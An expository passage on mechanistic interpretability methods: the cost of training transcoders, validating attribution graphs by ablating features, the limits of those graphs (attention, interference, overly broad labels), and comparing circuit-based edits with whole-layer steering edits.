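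Training transcoders also takes a lot of computing power. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The method has nevertheless spread to open models. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, describes a software library that supports Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B and initially used a separate transcoder for each layer.

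### Checking a graph by editing features

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check the graph's predictions in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later ones. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. A graph therefore predicts an edit's immediate effects better than its effects many layers later.

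These experiments kept the attention weights fixed, which excludes side effects from changes in where later heads attend. The graphs can also miss the most important step when it happens in attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

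A feature's label can be too broad as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 12 different prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all 12. Because a concept can be split across several features in this way, the researchers group related features by hand and edit them together, which makes the edit less precise.

Feature edits can also have side effects through connections that normally do nothing. The weight of the direct connection between two features is the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. This is the same r · v that determines whether an ordinary steering vector changes another concept. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that never occur together in ordinary text. They call this interference and try to filter it out by emphasising pairs that are often active together. This filtering helps explain ordinary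 behaviour, but forcing a feature on in an unusual context may activate the connections that the filter removed.

### Circuit edits compared with whole-layer edits

The most useful comparison for someone editing a model would count the side effects of a circuit edit and of a whole-layer edit with the same intended effect. Ameisen and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Méloux, Wu, Makou, Anani and their colleagues in their studies of stability. Their experiments measured edge overlap, performance on the task or changes in features that the graph already included. Indirect evidence is mixed. The addition experiment shows that an edit can change one part of a computation and leave another mostly unchanged. In *AxBench*, however, steering with sparse autoencoder features, which were not chosen by tracing a circuit, did worse overall than steering with the difference in means.

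A circuit might offer both a cleaner direction to edit along and a smaller set of components that receive the change, and the comparison would also have to separate these two advantages. A fair experiment would test a feature direction and an ordinary steering vector, sending each both to all later components and to those in the circuit alone. It would let attention respond normally to the edit and include templates not used to find the circuit.
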